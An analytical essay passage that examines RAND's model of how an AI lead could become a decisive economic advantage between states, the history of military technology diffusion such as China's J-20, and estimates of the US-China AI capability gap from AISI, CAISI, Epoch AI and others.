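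*Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) argued that one side could come to dominate even if AI changed the world gradually, in something like a much faster Industrial Revolution. RAND cites this post, but Kokotajlo concluded a few months after writing it that one of its key arguments was "importantly flawed", as he explained in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. RAND's own model is a more explicit argument than the post, since readers can check each step.

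Tobias Sytsma built the model, and RAND published it in February 2026. The model has a leader and a follower, which can be countries or blocs, and tracks three gaps between them. The technology gap (T) is the difference in how good their technology is. The deployment gap (D) is the difference in how much of the economy's work AI does. The hardware gap (H) is the difference in the chips, data centres and energy available to run AI. Together these three gaps determine the income gap (Y).

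All four gaps are logarithms of ratios. A gap of 0 means the two sides are level, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. A constant gap in RAND's model is therefore a constant ratio, whereas in Gan's it is a constant difference.

The leader begins with a head start of between three months and two years, during which all three gaps get an extra push. Once the head start has faded, the gaps change each year as follows, where λT, λD and λH are single symbols:

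change in T = λT × T + β × D

change in D = ρ × T + λD × D − τ × (D − H)

change in H = μ × Y + λH × H

The technology equation has two parts, λT (lambda) and β (beta). λT is the effect of the technology gap on itself. If λT is negative, the follower catches up through diffusion. If it is positive, the leader's better technology helps it improve faster than the follower can copy. β measures learning by doing, which is what a country learns from using AI widely.

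Deployment depends partly on technology, because better AI is worth using in more places, and ρ (rho) measures how strong this dependence is. λD is always negative, because followers adopt AI too and the leader eventually runs out of new uses for it. The τ (tau) term holds deployment back, but only when the deployment gap is larger than the hardware gap. In that case, the leader learns only from the systems it has the hardware to run, so H replaces D in the technology equation.

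In the hardware equation, μ (mu) measures how much of the leader's extra income goes into chips, data centres and power. λH is negative because the follower builds data centres and chip factories too.

The sign of λT depends on whether advances in AI speed up further AI research. If both countries' technology improved exponentially at the same rate, diffusion alone would make λT negative. For λT to be positive, progress has to speed up as technology improves, and by enough to outweigh what the follower copies. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that this happens only if more efficient algorithms strongly improve the abilities AI needs to find the next improvement.

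### What makes the gap run away

In RAND's model, the gap can widen without limit even when λT is negative. RAND illustrates this with several sets of made-up numbers. The set it calls "stable gap" uses β = 0.2, ρ = 0.4, μ = 0.05 and −0.15 for all three λs, which means each gap would shrink by about 15% a year if nothing sustained it.

Suppose hardware is plentiful and the technology gap is 1. That gap can sustain a deployment gap of 0.4/0.15, or about 2.7, which can in turn sustain a technology gap of 2.7 × 0.2/0.15, or about 3.6. Because 3.6 is larger than the original 1, the gap widens, despite the name "stable gap".

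Now suppose hardware is scarce. A technology gap of 1 brings in enough extra income to sustain a hardware gap of 0.5. That hardware gap sustains a technology gap of only 0.5 × 0.2/0.15, or about 0.67, so the technology gap shrinks. It takes about 30 years to halve, which is why it looks stable over RAND's 20-year horizon.

RAND expresses these calculations as two conditions. When hardware is plentiful and λT is negative, the gap runs away if

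β × ρ > λT × λD

and when hardware is scarce it runs away if

β × μ > λT × (λH + μ)

The left side of each condition is the strength of the feedback, and the right side is the strength of the forces that erode the gap. The next table applies both conditions to three of RAND's examples, assuming that investment responds quickly to income.

| RAND's example | Hardware plentiful: feedback and erosion | Hardware scarce: feedback and erosion | What happens to the gap |
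|---|---|---|---|
| "Development flywheel" | 0.81 and 0.04 | 0.09 and 0.02 | Widens in both cases |
| "Stable gap" | 0.08 and 0.0225 | 0.010 and 0.015 | Widens only if hardware is plentiful |
| "Scaling wall" | 0.005 and 0.0625 | 0.0005 and 0.06 | Shrinks in both cases |

The "development flywheel" shows how a leader could pull away without AI that accelerates its own development. The technology gap would otherwise shrink by about 20% a year, but the leader learns so much from using AI, and each improvement leads to so much more use, that the gap widens. In the "scaling wall", both effects are weak and the two sides soon draw level.

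Scarce hardware limits how quickly the leader can put its technology to use, which helps the follower. But if the leader invests enough of its extra income in chips and power, it can get around the shortage while the follower is still held back by it. RAND calls this a hardware moat.

Whatever its initial size, a lead widens if feedback is stronger than erosion and shrinks if feedback is weaker. A state that is barely ahead should therefore care more about how strong the feedback is than about the exact size of its lead.

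A positive λT is enough to cause runaway growth in the gap across the range of values RAND considers, even if all the other links are weak. Slow investment delays the effect on income, but when hardware is plentiful, it does not change whether the gap widens.

### What the simulations found

Nobody knows the true values of these parameters, so RAND ran the model 4,000 times, drawing values at random from wide ranges and simulating 20 years in each run. It tried head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months, with both fast and slow investment.

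The gap eventually closed in about 20% of the runs. In about half of the runs, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, which would require it to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower's. In the remaining runs the gap widened slowly, and after 20 years the leader was on average only about 30% richer than the follower.

A longer head start made very large gaps more common. With fast investment, the gap reached a hundredfold in 46% of runs after a three-month head start and in 62% after a two-year one. But the share of runs in which the gap closed stayed near 20%, as expected from the two conditions.

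Self-reinforcing AI progress (a positive λT) was present in 96% of the runs that reached a hundredfold gap. The other 82 runs reached it mostly through the hardware moat. Only two relied solely on the loop between deployment and learning, because a leader that deploys AI quickly usually runs short of hardware. RAND reports that the median time to a hundredfold gap was about 10 years with self-reinforcing progress and 14.5 years without it, though some of the runs with it took only three years.

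RAND also tested what the follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. The more effective of two strategies, "full-stack denial", restricts the leader's access to advanced computing and slows its research and hardware expansion. At medium strength, it prevented a hundredfold gap in 67.5% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress, but in only 6.2% of those with it. At full strength, the figures were 92.8% and 11.5%. "Ecosystem containment", which makes it harder for the leader to sell and use its AI abroad, prevented a hundredfold gap in only 19.3% of the runs without self-reinforcing progress and in fewer than 1% of those with it, even at full strength.

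Acting early helped the follower. When it started full-strength denial at a much smaller income gap, it avoided a hundredfold gap in about a quarter of the runs with self-reinforcing progress. RAND concludes that a follower that waits for clear proof that it is falling behind may act too late.

### How far to trust the results

The simulations help show which feedback matters, but they do not show how likely a decisive economic advantage is. RAND drew λT evenly from −0.30 to 0.50. About 62% of that range is above zero, so about 62% of the runs assumed self-reinforcing progress from the start, and the gap was bound to widen in those runs. People disagree mainly about whether AI research will reinforce itself in this way, and RAND's choice of range largely settles that question within the simulations.

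About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λT, and 1,942 of these (78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 5% reached a hundredfold gap, and more than half eventually saw the gap close. Someone who gave self-reinforcing progress a one-in-five chance but accepted all of RAND's other assumptions would expect a hundredfold gap about 20% of the time instead of 50%.

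The strength of the feedback matters as well as its sign. RAND set this strength, λT, at 0.1 to illustrate an intelligence explosion, but half the values in the simulations' range are higher. On its own, a λT of 0.1 would turn a twofold technology lead into a lead of about 2.5 times after three years, while a λT of 0.5 would turn it into a lead of about 22 times.

RAND's reasoning for the upper limit of 0.5 is also shaky. RAND starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, and assumes that automated research quadruples the pace of this progress for the leader alone. It then assumes that only half of the improvement matters for technology in general, and that only a quarter of the leader's gain lasts after others have copied what they can. This gives about 0.53 a year, which RAND rounds down.

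But 0.53 is the amount by which the leader would pull away each year, so in the technology equation it would be a fixed annual addition to the gap. RAND instead uses it for λT, which is multiplied by the gap. The two are equal only when the gap, T, is 1, meaning that the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good. At larger gaps, RAND's version adds more each year than its own calculation supports, and the excess grows with the gap. At smaller gaps, it adds too little.

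The ranges for learning and deployment also favour divergence. RAND drew β and ρ evenly between 0 and 1, and says there is no historical evidence to base them on. If both are 0.5, the feedback is 0.25. The strongest erosion RAND allows when hardware is plentiful is 0.30 × 0.36, or about 0.11, so with mid-range values the gap keeps growing unless hardware is scarce.

Diffusion, on the other hand, may be faster than RAND allows. A technology gap halves in a little over two years at the fastest rate in RAND's range, but would halve in six and a half months at Gan's rate. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because Gan measures AI capability on his own scale and RAND measures the quality of technology across the economy. But if we put Gan's rate into RAND's equations, the "stable gap" closes even with plentiful hardware, and the "development flywheel" produces a runaway lead only when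 hardware is plentiful.

The weak results for interventions against self-reinforcing progress also depend on which policies RAND tested. Its strongest policy lowers λT by only 0.06, although λT can be as high as 0.50. A cut that small will rarely turn a positive λT negative, so in most runs the policy could only slow the leader down. The simulations show that modest interference would probably fail against strong feedback, but they don't rule out that other interventions could work. The better results without self-reinforcing progress come from only about 80 runs, so their exact percentages deserve caution too.

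RAND assumes that AI can do everything people can do, so a shortage of human workers no longer limits the economy. As long as people still do much of the work, a lead in deploying AI adds less to income, which weakens the feedback. When RAND instead assumed that AI replaces people only imperfectly, it found that a decisive economic advantage was still possible. It could not say in general whether imperfect replacement would widen or narrow the income gap, because that depends on how much AI each side is already using.

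The model also leaves out third countries, alliances, and trade in goods and services. Forethought's argument about trading blocs suggests that these omissions could matter a lot. A follower with access to most of the world's markets and factories is in a much better position than an isolated follower with the same technology.

Holding each parameter constant for all 20 years is another simplification. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models AI research with feedback that can change over time. Better AI makes research more productive, but only part of the gain may survive the development process, the gain takes time to arrive, and further improvements get harder as the frontier advances. λT could then be positive for a few years, while the leader pulls away quickly, and negative afterwards, as diffusion begins to close the gap.

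The equations are also linear, so the effect of each gap is always proportional to its size, and a gap can grow without limit. RAND notes that catching up may get easier as the gap widens, because there is more worth copying. Including this effect would make divergence less common, and any gap that still grew would eventually level off at some very large size.

For example, suppose λT is 0.10 when the two sides are level and falls by 0.02 for each unit of the technology gap. If nothing else affects the gap, it stops growing at 5, when the leader's technology is about 150 times as good as the follower's. If λT falls twice as fast, the gap stops growing at 2.5, when the leader's technology is about 12 times as good. So whether a self-reinforcing lead ends in dominance or in a large but manageable advantage could depend on how much easier catching up becomes as the gap widens. RAND does not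 estimate this.

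## How rivals catch up and what slows them

Gan's equation uses a single rate of diffusion, but some parts of a technology spread much faster than others. A rival can read a research paper on the day it appears, yet may need decades to learn how to build a good jet engine. The retention premise, that a leader gains more from its discoveries than its rivals do, is therefore more plausible for some technologies than for others.

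### The advantages of starting late

Countries that start late can copy what already works. The economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron called this the advantage of backwardness. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) explains how it is supposed to apply to weapons. A latecomer saves money on research, avoids designs that have failed elsewhere, and can spend what it saves on improving the original. In 1905 most of Japan's warships were British-made. Japan bought foreign ships, studied and tested them exhaustively, and by 1913 had commissioned two battleships that were larger and faster than their British counterparts.

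Latecomers also have less existing equipment to protect, and fewer careers that depend on it. Horowitz thinks this helped the American and Japanese navies make better use of aircraft carriers than the British navy did.

China has tried to use these advantages. According to MITRE's *Arming the Eagle, Outpacing the Dragon* (2022), its armed forces put most of their technical effort into using inventions from elsewhere, which they buy, reverse engineer, steal or take from commercial industry. The copying can be very close. The Strategist's *Something old, something new* (2025) notes that China's KJ-600 has the same four-finned tail as the American E-2 Hawkeye, down to a rudder on only one of the two inner fins.

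### Why modern weapons are hard to copy

Gilli and Gilli argue that the advantage of backwardness has shrunk because weapons have become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of parts in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Parts can interfere with each other, so the number of possible problems grows faster than the number of parts. An aircraft with 300 parts has about 45,000 pairs, and one with 300,000 has about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, but engineers have to find the ones that do. Software has grown too, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 fighter of 1958 to 5.6 million in the F-35 of 2015.

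To copy such a weapon, a country needs absorptive capacity, meaning the laboratories, test facilities, skilled workers and experience that let it use someone else's work. The idea comes from research on companies. *Absorptive Capacity* (1990) cites evidence that companies doing their own research are better at using outside knowledge.

A century ago, countries could get much of this capacity from civilian industry. During the First World War, Rolls-Royce was delivering very reliable aircraft engines within a year of starting to make them. Modern weapons often need precision that no civilian factory has. The Soviet Union learned from a spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to produce them.

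Much of the knowledge is also tacit, meaning people pick it up through experience and cannot fully write it down. Even the original maker can lose it. The United States produced a material for its nuclear warheads in the 1980s and kept few records of the process. By the time it needed more, almost everyone who knew how to make it had retired or left. Relearning the process took ten years and more than $90 million. An Air Force study in 2017 found that restarting production of the F-22 stealth fighter, which had ended six years earlier, would cost about $10 billion.

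Japan's later experience suggests how much had changed. By the 1980s the country was a world leader in high technology and had been making weapons with the United States for decades. But the F-2 fighter it developed from the American F-16C was no better than the original and cost at least twice as much.

### The J-20 and the F-22

Gilli and Gilli's main test case is China's attempt to match the F-22, which entered service in 2005. China had several advantages. Its military spending grew about tenfold between 1991 and 2017. Its hackers accessed about 50 terabytes of Pentagon data, including designs for stealth fighters, and it obtained an American F-117 stealth aircraft that had crashed in Serbia. It could also buy and study Russian engines.

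China put its own stealth fighter, the J-20, into service in 2017, but Gilli and Gilli judged it inferior to the F-22. Radar could detect it more easily from the side and rear, and small wings near the nose made it more visible from the front. Its engines were a bigger problem. China spent about $22 billion on fighter engines between 2010 and 2015, yet the J-20 flew with underpowered engines, first Russian and then Chinese. The engine China intended for it had serious faults, and one unit exploded during a ground test.

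The evidence on electronics is thinner. Little was known publicly about the J-20's radar or its software for combining sensor data, so Gilli and Gilli reasoned from reported faults in the jet's flight-control software, which is easier to write than the sensor software.

Gilli and Gilli's claim that copying saved China little time or money is also open to question. By their dates, the J-20 and the F-22 each took about 20 years to develop. But The Aviationist's *Let's Talk About Reports That China Used Stolen U.S. Military Technology* (2023) dates the start of the J-20 to 2006 or 2007, which would cut China's time to about ten years. Gilli and Gilli put the cost of a J-20 at $100 million to $120 million and that of an F-22 at $143 million, which is a saving of 16% to 30%, not the 14% to 20% they give. The Aviationist also reports an estimate by Matt McInnis, a China analyst, that espionage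 and Russian help had cut China's gap with the West from 20 or 30 years to 10 or 15.

Gilli and Gilli contrast the J-20 with Germany's quick imitation of the British battleship Dreadnought. Robert Farley, a professor who writes on military technology, objected in *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (The Diplomat, 2019) that the Dreadnought mostly rearranged existing technology, while stealth required new research. Gilli and Gilli replied in *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (The Diplomat, 2019) that some of the battleship's components were barely out of development, and that the F-22 also built on earlier aircraft.

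Farley's stronger point is that the theory leaves out influences on the spread of weapons other than their complexity. Many countries can build cruise and ballistic missiles, and China seems to have mastered precision-guided weapons more easily than stealth. Legal trade can spread a technology even when it is difficult to make, while export controls can hold back an easy one.

China has made a lot of progress since this debate. *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, a January 2026 paper from the British defence institute RUSI, reports that China had about 50 fairly immature J-20s in 2020 and about 300 in service by mid-2025. Annual production rose from about 20 to about 120, and the current version is technologically mature. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, cites one specialist's estimate that China had received about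 500 by mid-2026. The US Air Force has 185 F-22s, though it also flies the newer F-35.

Newer J-20s use Chinese engines. China has also flown two more advanced combat aircraft, which, according to The Strategist, should have ended the idea that Chinese industry only copies the West. China has gained some tacit knowledge by hiring people who had it. RUSI attributes part of the improvement in Chinese pilot training to experienced former Western aircrew who went to teach there.

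The United States still has an advantage in stealth aircraft. Engine performance and reliability still limit China's J-20 fighter by American standards, according to 19FortyFive's *Forget the F-35 or F-47*. Stealth bombers have been even harder for China to match. Asia Times' *The myth of Russia and China's peer stealth threat* (2025) notes that China had yet to field an equivalent of the American B-2, which had been in service for 27 years.

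This evidence suggests that complexity delays imitation without preventing it. China took 12 years after the F-22 entered service to field any stealth fighter, and about 20 years to field one in large numbers. That fits with Gilli and Gilli, who claimed only that China could not catch up quickly and cheaply. The United States also made the task easier by ending F-22 production in 2011, since China could then overtake the American fleet in numbers even with a somewhat worse aircraft.

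### Adoption capacity

A state that can build or buy a new weapon may still be unable to use it well. Under Horowitz's adoption-capacity theory, who adopts a military innovation depends on its financial cost and the organisational change it requires. He applies the theory to AI in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*.

The financial side depends on the unit price and on whether the technology has commercial uses, since companies help spread what they can sell. The organisational side depends on whether the innovation changes what a force sees as its main job or threatens its highest-status members. An air force run by fighter pilots, for example, may be slow to invest in drones. The US military declined to fund the X-47B, a drone that could take off from and land on aircraft carriers by itself. Horowitz attributes this partly to bureaucratic resistance.

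Costly innovations favour established powers because few others can afford them, but disruptive ones can favour newcomers, which have fewer habits and senior careers to protect. Leading armed forces also tend to believe they are still ahead until a rival shows otherwise. In 1940 Germany, Britain and France all had tanks, trucks, radios and aircraft, but Germany gained a large edge in the Battle of France by using them together in a new way.

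The table shows what the theory implies for different combinations of cost and disruption.

| | Little organisational change | A lot of organisational change |
|---|---|---|
| **Low cost** | Spreads widely, so early leads are short. Example: software that sorts drone video | Adaptable forces gain, including newcomers. Example: Germany's new way of fighting in 1940 |
| **High cost** | Established powers gain. Example: stealth fighters | Few states adopt it, and a rich state that cannot change may fall behind. Example: aircraft carriers |

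Carriers are demanding in both ways. The Soviet Union tried for decades to master carrier warfare and failed. By 2018 the Chinese navy had been working on it for two decades and was only starting to become competent.

The theory is easier to apply in hindsight because a force's willingness to change, unlike the cost, often becomes clear only when it tries. Horowitz acknowledges a similar risk of circular reasoning in explanations based on military culture.

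### How the theory fits AI so far

Horowitz expected in 2018 that military AI would spread faster if it grew out of commercial AI than if it came from defence research. If it grew out of commercial AI, many countries would compete, as they did in steel and chemicals in the late 19th century. If it was purely military, such as an algorithm that coordinates a whole battle, rivals would have to steal the technology or make the same breakthroughs themselves. Even image recognition, which has civilian uses, would need extra protection against hacking and deception for military use.

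AI models themselves now seem to be following the faster path. In a 2026 article for West Point's Modern War Institute, Captain Kyle Dotterrer, a research scientist at the Army Cyber Institute, reports that open-weight models are about three months behind the best models and that frontier capabilities can run on consumer hardware within a year. He also reports that the Pentagon aims to integrate commercial models within 30 days of public release.

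But fewer countries have kept up than Horowitz thought possible. He suggested that companies in Brazil, Germany, Japan and Singapore could become leaders or fast followers. All the companies that Dotterrer lists as competing with America's top laboratories, such as Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai, are Chinese. This fits Horowitz's warning that advanced AI might cost too much for most countries.

Running a trained system once takes much less computing power than training it, as Horowitz expected, but Dotterrer points out that armed forces using AI continuously need a lot of computing power to run it. Ships and aircraft also need models that work on onboard hardware, because they may lose contact with distant data centres.

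Horowitz's prediction that AI from purely military research would spread more slowly is harder to check, because governments reveal little about their battle-management systems. His article also dealt with narrow AI, built for a single task, whereas the models that have spread quickly are general. Armed forces may be able to adapt a general model for some of the jobs he thought would need purely military research.

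### Ideas that cross borders in months

Dotterrer uses the term "idea fluidity" for how easily AI methods cross borders through published papers, open-weight models and the movement of researchers. After Meta's LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, outside developers produced new versions within weeks. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, recombined techniques from Western research, and other Chinese laboratories built on it within months. Almost half of R1's roughly 200 authors had studied only in China, so the ideas did not have to come through people trained abroad.

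Dotterrer argues that if nobody can keep the ideas to themselves, the advantage goes to states with the compute and skilled people to use them, and to those that put new systems into service fastest. He thinks the United States has strengths in all of these but cannot take any of them for granted. It has over 4,000 data centres to China's 400 or so, although this count ignores their size. China has more than twice as much electricity generating capacity and is adding to it 15 times as fast. Between 2019 and 2022, the share of top AI researchers working at American institutions fell from 59% to 42%, while China's share rose from 11% to 28%.

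Dotterrer thinks China also has an institutional advantage because it has designed its system to move commercial technology into military use quickly. He therefore expects the state that fields discoveries fastest to win the race, even if another state makes more of them.

This argument casts doubt only on whether a state can keep a lead in ideas. A state with more compute and better-trained people could stay ahead for years even if every laboratory published its methods, because it could do more with those methods.

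### Whether short leads are worth racing for

*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) argues that governments are giving up safety rules in the hope of turning a short burst of speed into a lasting lead. Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, thinks recent experience of how quickly AI advances spread counts against that hope. Supporters of racing expect the lead to last because they think rivals will struggle to match the leader's investment, buy advanced chips or lure customers away from its platforms.

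On Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers, the best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. The lead shrank even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing infrastructure as China. Copying earlier progress also became cheaper, with the cost of training a model as good as GPT-3 falling from $4.6 million in 2020 to $450,000 two years later. Abiri argues that if advantages disappear within months, governments that drop safety rules are accepting permanent risks for a temporary benefit.

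Some of this evidence is weaker than it looks. Cheaper training helps a follower reach the level the leader had two years ago, but the leader can use the same savings to advance further. Test scores also converge when both sides approach full marks. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the American lead fell from 17.5 percentage points to 0.3 in a year. Such a test can show that Chinese models now answer its questions well, but it is a poor measure of any American lead on harder work.

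Even a short lead could be valuable. Abiri accepts that sacrificing safety might be rational if a year of superiority let a state secure critical infrastructure or achieve breakthroughs in defence. His argument against racing therefore depends both on how quickly the technology spreads and on how much a state could do with its lead before rivals caught up.

Fast diffusion does support Abiri in another way. A state that slows down to test its systems loses less by coming second than it would if rivals could keep their discoveries to themselves. That state would still need the compute and expertise to use what others had found.

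### What spreads slowly

Chip manufacturing is the part of AI that most resembles jet engines, since stolen designs are of limited use without the industry to build them. During the Cold War, East Germany's spies helped it reverse engineer the IBM 360, a leading mainframe computer of the 1960s. But according to an article on OODA Loop, industrial espionage fell short in the late 1970s and 1980s, when the country tried to make advanced memory chips. The article also cites research that found more espionage led to fewer patent applications. One of the researchers, Meyersson, called spying "a way to keep up" and said it was not a strategy for becoming a world leader.

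Large-scale compute is easier to acquire than the ability to make chips, because a country can buy finished chips if export controls allow it. But it is very expensive. Abiri cites an OpenAI estimate that a single five-gigawatt data centre could cost $100 billion. Also, unlike an idea, the same chips cannot serve every rival at once.

Unpublished methods are a weaker barrier, as DeepSeek's quick response to o1 suggests. But rivals can learn little from a new model about the many small decisions behind a successful training run, and this knowledge mostly moves with people. AI workers change jobs often. Abiri cites a survey in which a third of those with one to five years' experience had done so within the past year. Dotterrer notes, however, that top researchers moved between countries less in 2022 than in 2019. Unwritten knowledge may therefore spread quickly among Californian companies and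 much more slowly from California to China.

A spy who steals an AI model's parameters has the finished product and needs only enough chips and ordinary engineering skill to run it, whereas one who steals the F-22's blueprints still has to learn how to build the aircraft. The thief can use the model without the tacit knowledge that went into making it, but doesn't learn from the theft how to make a better one. A state that relied on stolen models, or on distillation, might stay close behind the leader yet find it hard to overtake.

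Trained organisations may be among the hardest things to copy. Adapting a general model to a military task takes people who understand both the software and the operation, and Dotterrer considers much of their knowledge tacit. The US Army trains officers for this work but promotes them less often than other officers. Their four years of study and technical service leave too little time for the posts they need to advance, and private companies are eager to hire those who leave. Gilli and Gilli likewise expected in 2019 that armed forces would need heavy investment and much trial and error to integrate AI into their weapons.

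These barriers protect whichever state has already overcome them, which may not be the one with the best AI. American chip designers and data centres are hard to match, and so are China's electricity supply and its capacity to build 120 stealth fighters a year. If AI methods keep spreading within months, these strengths will matter more to the balance of power because they take longer to copy.

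## How large the AI gap between the United States and China is

In the second half of 2026, the best Chinese AI models were probably four to eight months behind the best American models that the public could use. Published estimates vary much more widely. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) came out the day after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July, while US government testers see the American lead growing. Much of the disagreement comes from what people test and whether they measure the gap in months or in points.

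### What the tests found

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) measures how far a new open-weight model lags behind closed models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well and counting the months between their releases. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, covers two Chinese models. AISI gave each model five attempts at each of 70 short cybersecurity tasks, ranging from beginner to expert level. GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, did about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of four months.

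AISI also ran each model ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5 from November 2025, a lag of almost seven months. In AISI's unpublished tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025, the lag had been six to ten months.

The range of four to seven months fits only GLM-5.2. DeepSeek's V4-Pro, the other model, did worse in the network attack than an American model that was seven months older and had not been at the frontier even when new. AISI gives the network results less weight because it has fewer of them, and thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open models by not tuning its set-up for them. GLM-5.2 matched models from before April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 brought some of the largest jumps in cyber capability that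 AISI has seen.

Later in July, AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tested Kimi K3. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting software flaws, K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. The leading American models averaged 76%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. In the simulated network attack, K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the leading American models reached between steps 28 and 29. K3 finished the attack in one of ten runs, while the two best American models finished it in six and seven.

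These results are preliminary and come from only a few tests. The testers also switched off some of the American models' safeguards, so the scores compare the models' capabilities, not all of which are available to ordinary customers. In his CFR interview, Chris McGuire took the assessment to mean that K3 was about six months behind in cyber capabilities, and he estimated that China was six to eight months behind overall.

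In April 2026 CAISI also ran the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, science, mathematics and abstract reasoning, and found it about level with OpenAI's GPT-5, which was eight months older. DeepSeek's own results suggested a lag of only about two months. CAISI had committed to its tests in advance, so it is less likely to have picked ones that favoured American models. But it has an interest in the result, since its parent agency, NIST, describes it as central to efforts to "secure and advance American leadership in AI".

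Epoch AI, which has no such mission, found a similar result using its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the frontier of the index was American, and Chinese models were an average of seven months behind, with the gap ranging from four to 14 months.

Other estimates are much smaller. Bloomberg Intelligence, a financial research firm, compares the scores of the best American and Chinese models. It put the gap at 9% in May 2026 and 6% in June (The Next Web, *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*), and at about 3% by October (China Daily, *China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026). China Daily also quotes Zhang Yaqin, who heads an AI institute at Tsinghua University and thinks China is two to three months behind. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, by the pseudonymous writer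 scaling01, gives two quite different estimates for Kimi K3, based on two indexes.

| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best models of each country, 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | GLM-5.2, cybersecurity | 4 to 7 months |
| McGuire, for CFR | China overall, July 2026 | 6 to 8 months |
| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on Epoch's index | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
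| scaling01 | Kimi K3 on the Artificial Analysis index | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Zhang, in China Daily | China overall, October 2026 | 2 to 3 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence, in China Daily | Benchmark scores, October 2026 | About 3% |

### How 3% and half a year can both be true

The 3% figure comes from LiveBench, a general test of language models. *最新报告：美国对华AI领先优势降至3%，历史最低* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, gives the scores behind it. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model scored 83.4, which is 2.3 points or 2.8% higher. V4.1 Flash ranked sixth, so five models scored above it, all within 2.3 points. When scores are this close together near the top of a test, a large difference in ability may hardly change the score.

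CAISI's statistical method shows why. It gives each model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the chance of success depends on the difference between them:

chance of solving a task = 1 / (1 + e^(difficulty − ability))

Suppose the leader has three times the follower's odds of solving any given task. On an easy test where the leader solves 97% of the tasks, the follower solves about 92%. On a harder test where the leader solves 50%, the follower solves 25%. The same difference in ability produces a gap of about 5 points on the easy test and 25 on the harder one.

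The next table shows how GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro did on six of CAISI's tests.

| Test | GPT-5.5 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (OTIS-AIME) | 100% | 97% | 3 |
| Science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% | 6 |
| Fixing software bugs (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% | 7 |
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% | 33 |
| Translating programs into other languages (PortBench) | 78% | 44% | 34 |
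| Cybersecurity challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% | 39 |

Across all its tests, CAISI put GPT-5.5 about 460 points ahead of DeepSeek on its ability scale, which means GPT-5.5 had more than ten times the odds of solving a given task. DeepSeek came close to matching it on the mathematics and science tests.

GPT-5.5 did about equally well on SWE-Bench Verified and PortBench, but DeepSeek trailed it by 7 points on the first and 34 on the second, so high scores alone can't explain why the gap varies between tests. SWE-Bench Verified is public and PortBench is not, so DeepSeek may have trained its model to do well on public tests. But GPT-5.4 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, scored nearly the same as DeepSeek on both, with 73% on SWE-Bench Verified and 41% on PortBench. PortBench may simply be better at separating the strongest models from the rest.

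A percentage gap also depends on the scale. On Epoch AI's index, scaling01 gave Kimi K3 a preliminary score of 155.5, against 160 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. K3's score is 2.8% lower, the same percentage as in the LiveBench comparison. But the index has no natural zero, so adding 100 to every score would shrink the percentage without changing the models. Epoch found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year since late 2024, which makes the 4.5-point gap about four months of progress.

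Percentages from different tests are even harder to compare. Stanford's 2026 AI Index put the American lead at 2.7% in March, and its summary, quoted by Fortune (2026), said China "appears to have nearly erased any U.S. lead". Bloomberg Intelligence put the lead for early 2026 at 15%.

The choice of tests also affects estimates of the gap in months. The Artificial Analysis index, the source of the estimate that K3 lags by about a month and a half, gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to tasks where models act as agents. Moonshot's own list of 35 benchmarks is weighted heavily towards images and agent work and has no cybersecurity tests, yet K3 beat Fable 5 on only 12 of them. K3 is very good at some kinds of coding, but that doesn't make it as capable as the American frontier models in general.

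Any measurement of the lag also goes out of date quickly, because the lag grows by a month every month until the next Chinese release. Artificial Analysis ranked K3 third in the world in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). If a country released one big model every six months and each was six months behind on arrival, its lag would grow from six months to twelve between releases, and average nine. Estimates may disagree partly because some were made just after a Chinese release and others just before one.

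China would need longer to reach the current frontier than the usual lag suggests, as in Gan's model. scaling01 estimated that K3 was about five months behind, but that Chinese models would not match Mythos Preview until around March 2027, about 11 months after Anthropic announced it in April 2026.

### Chips and export controls

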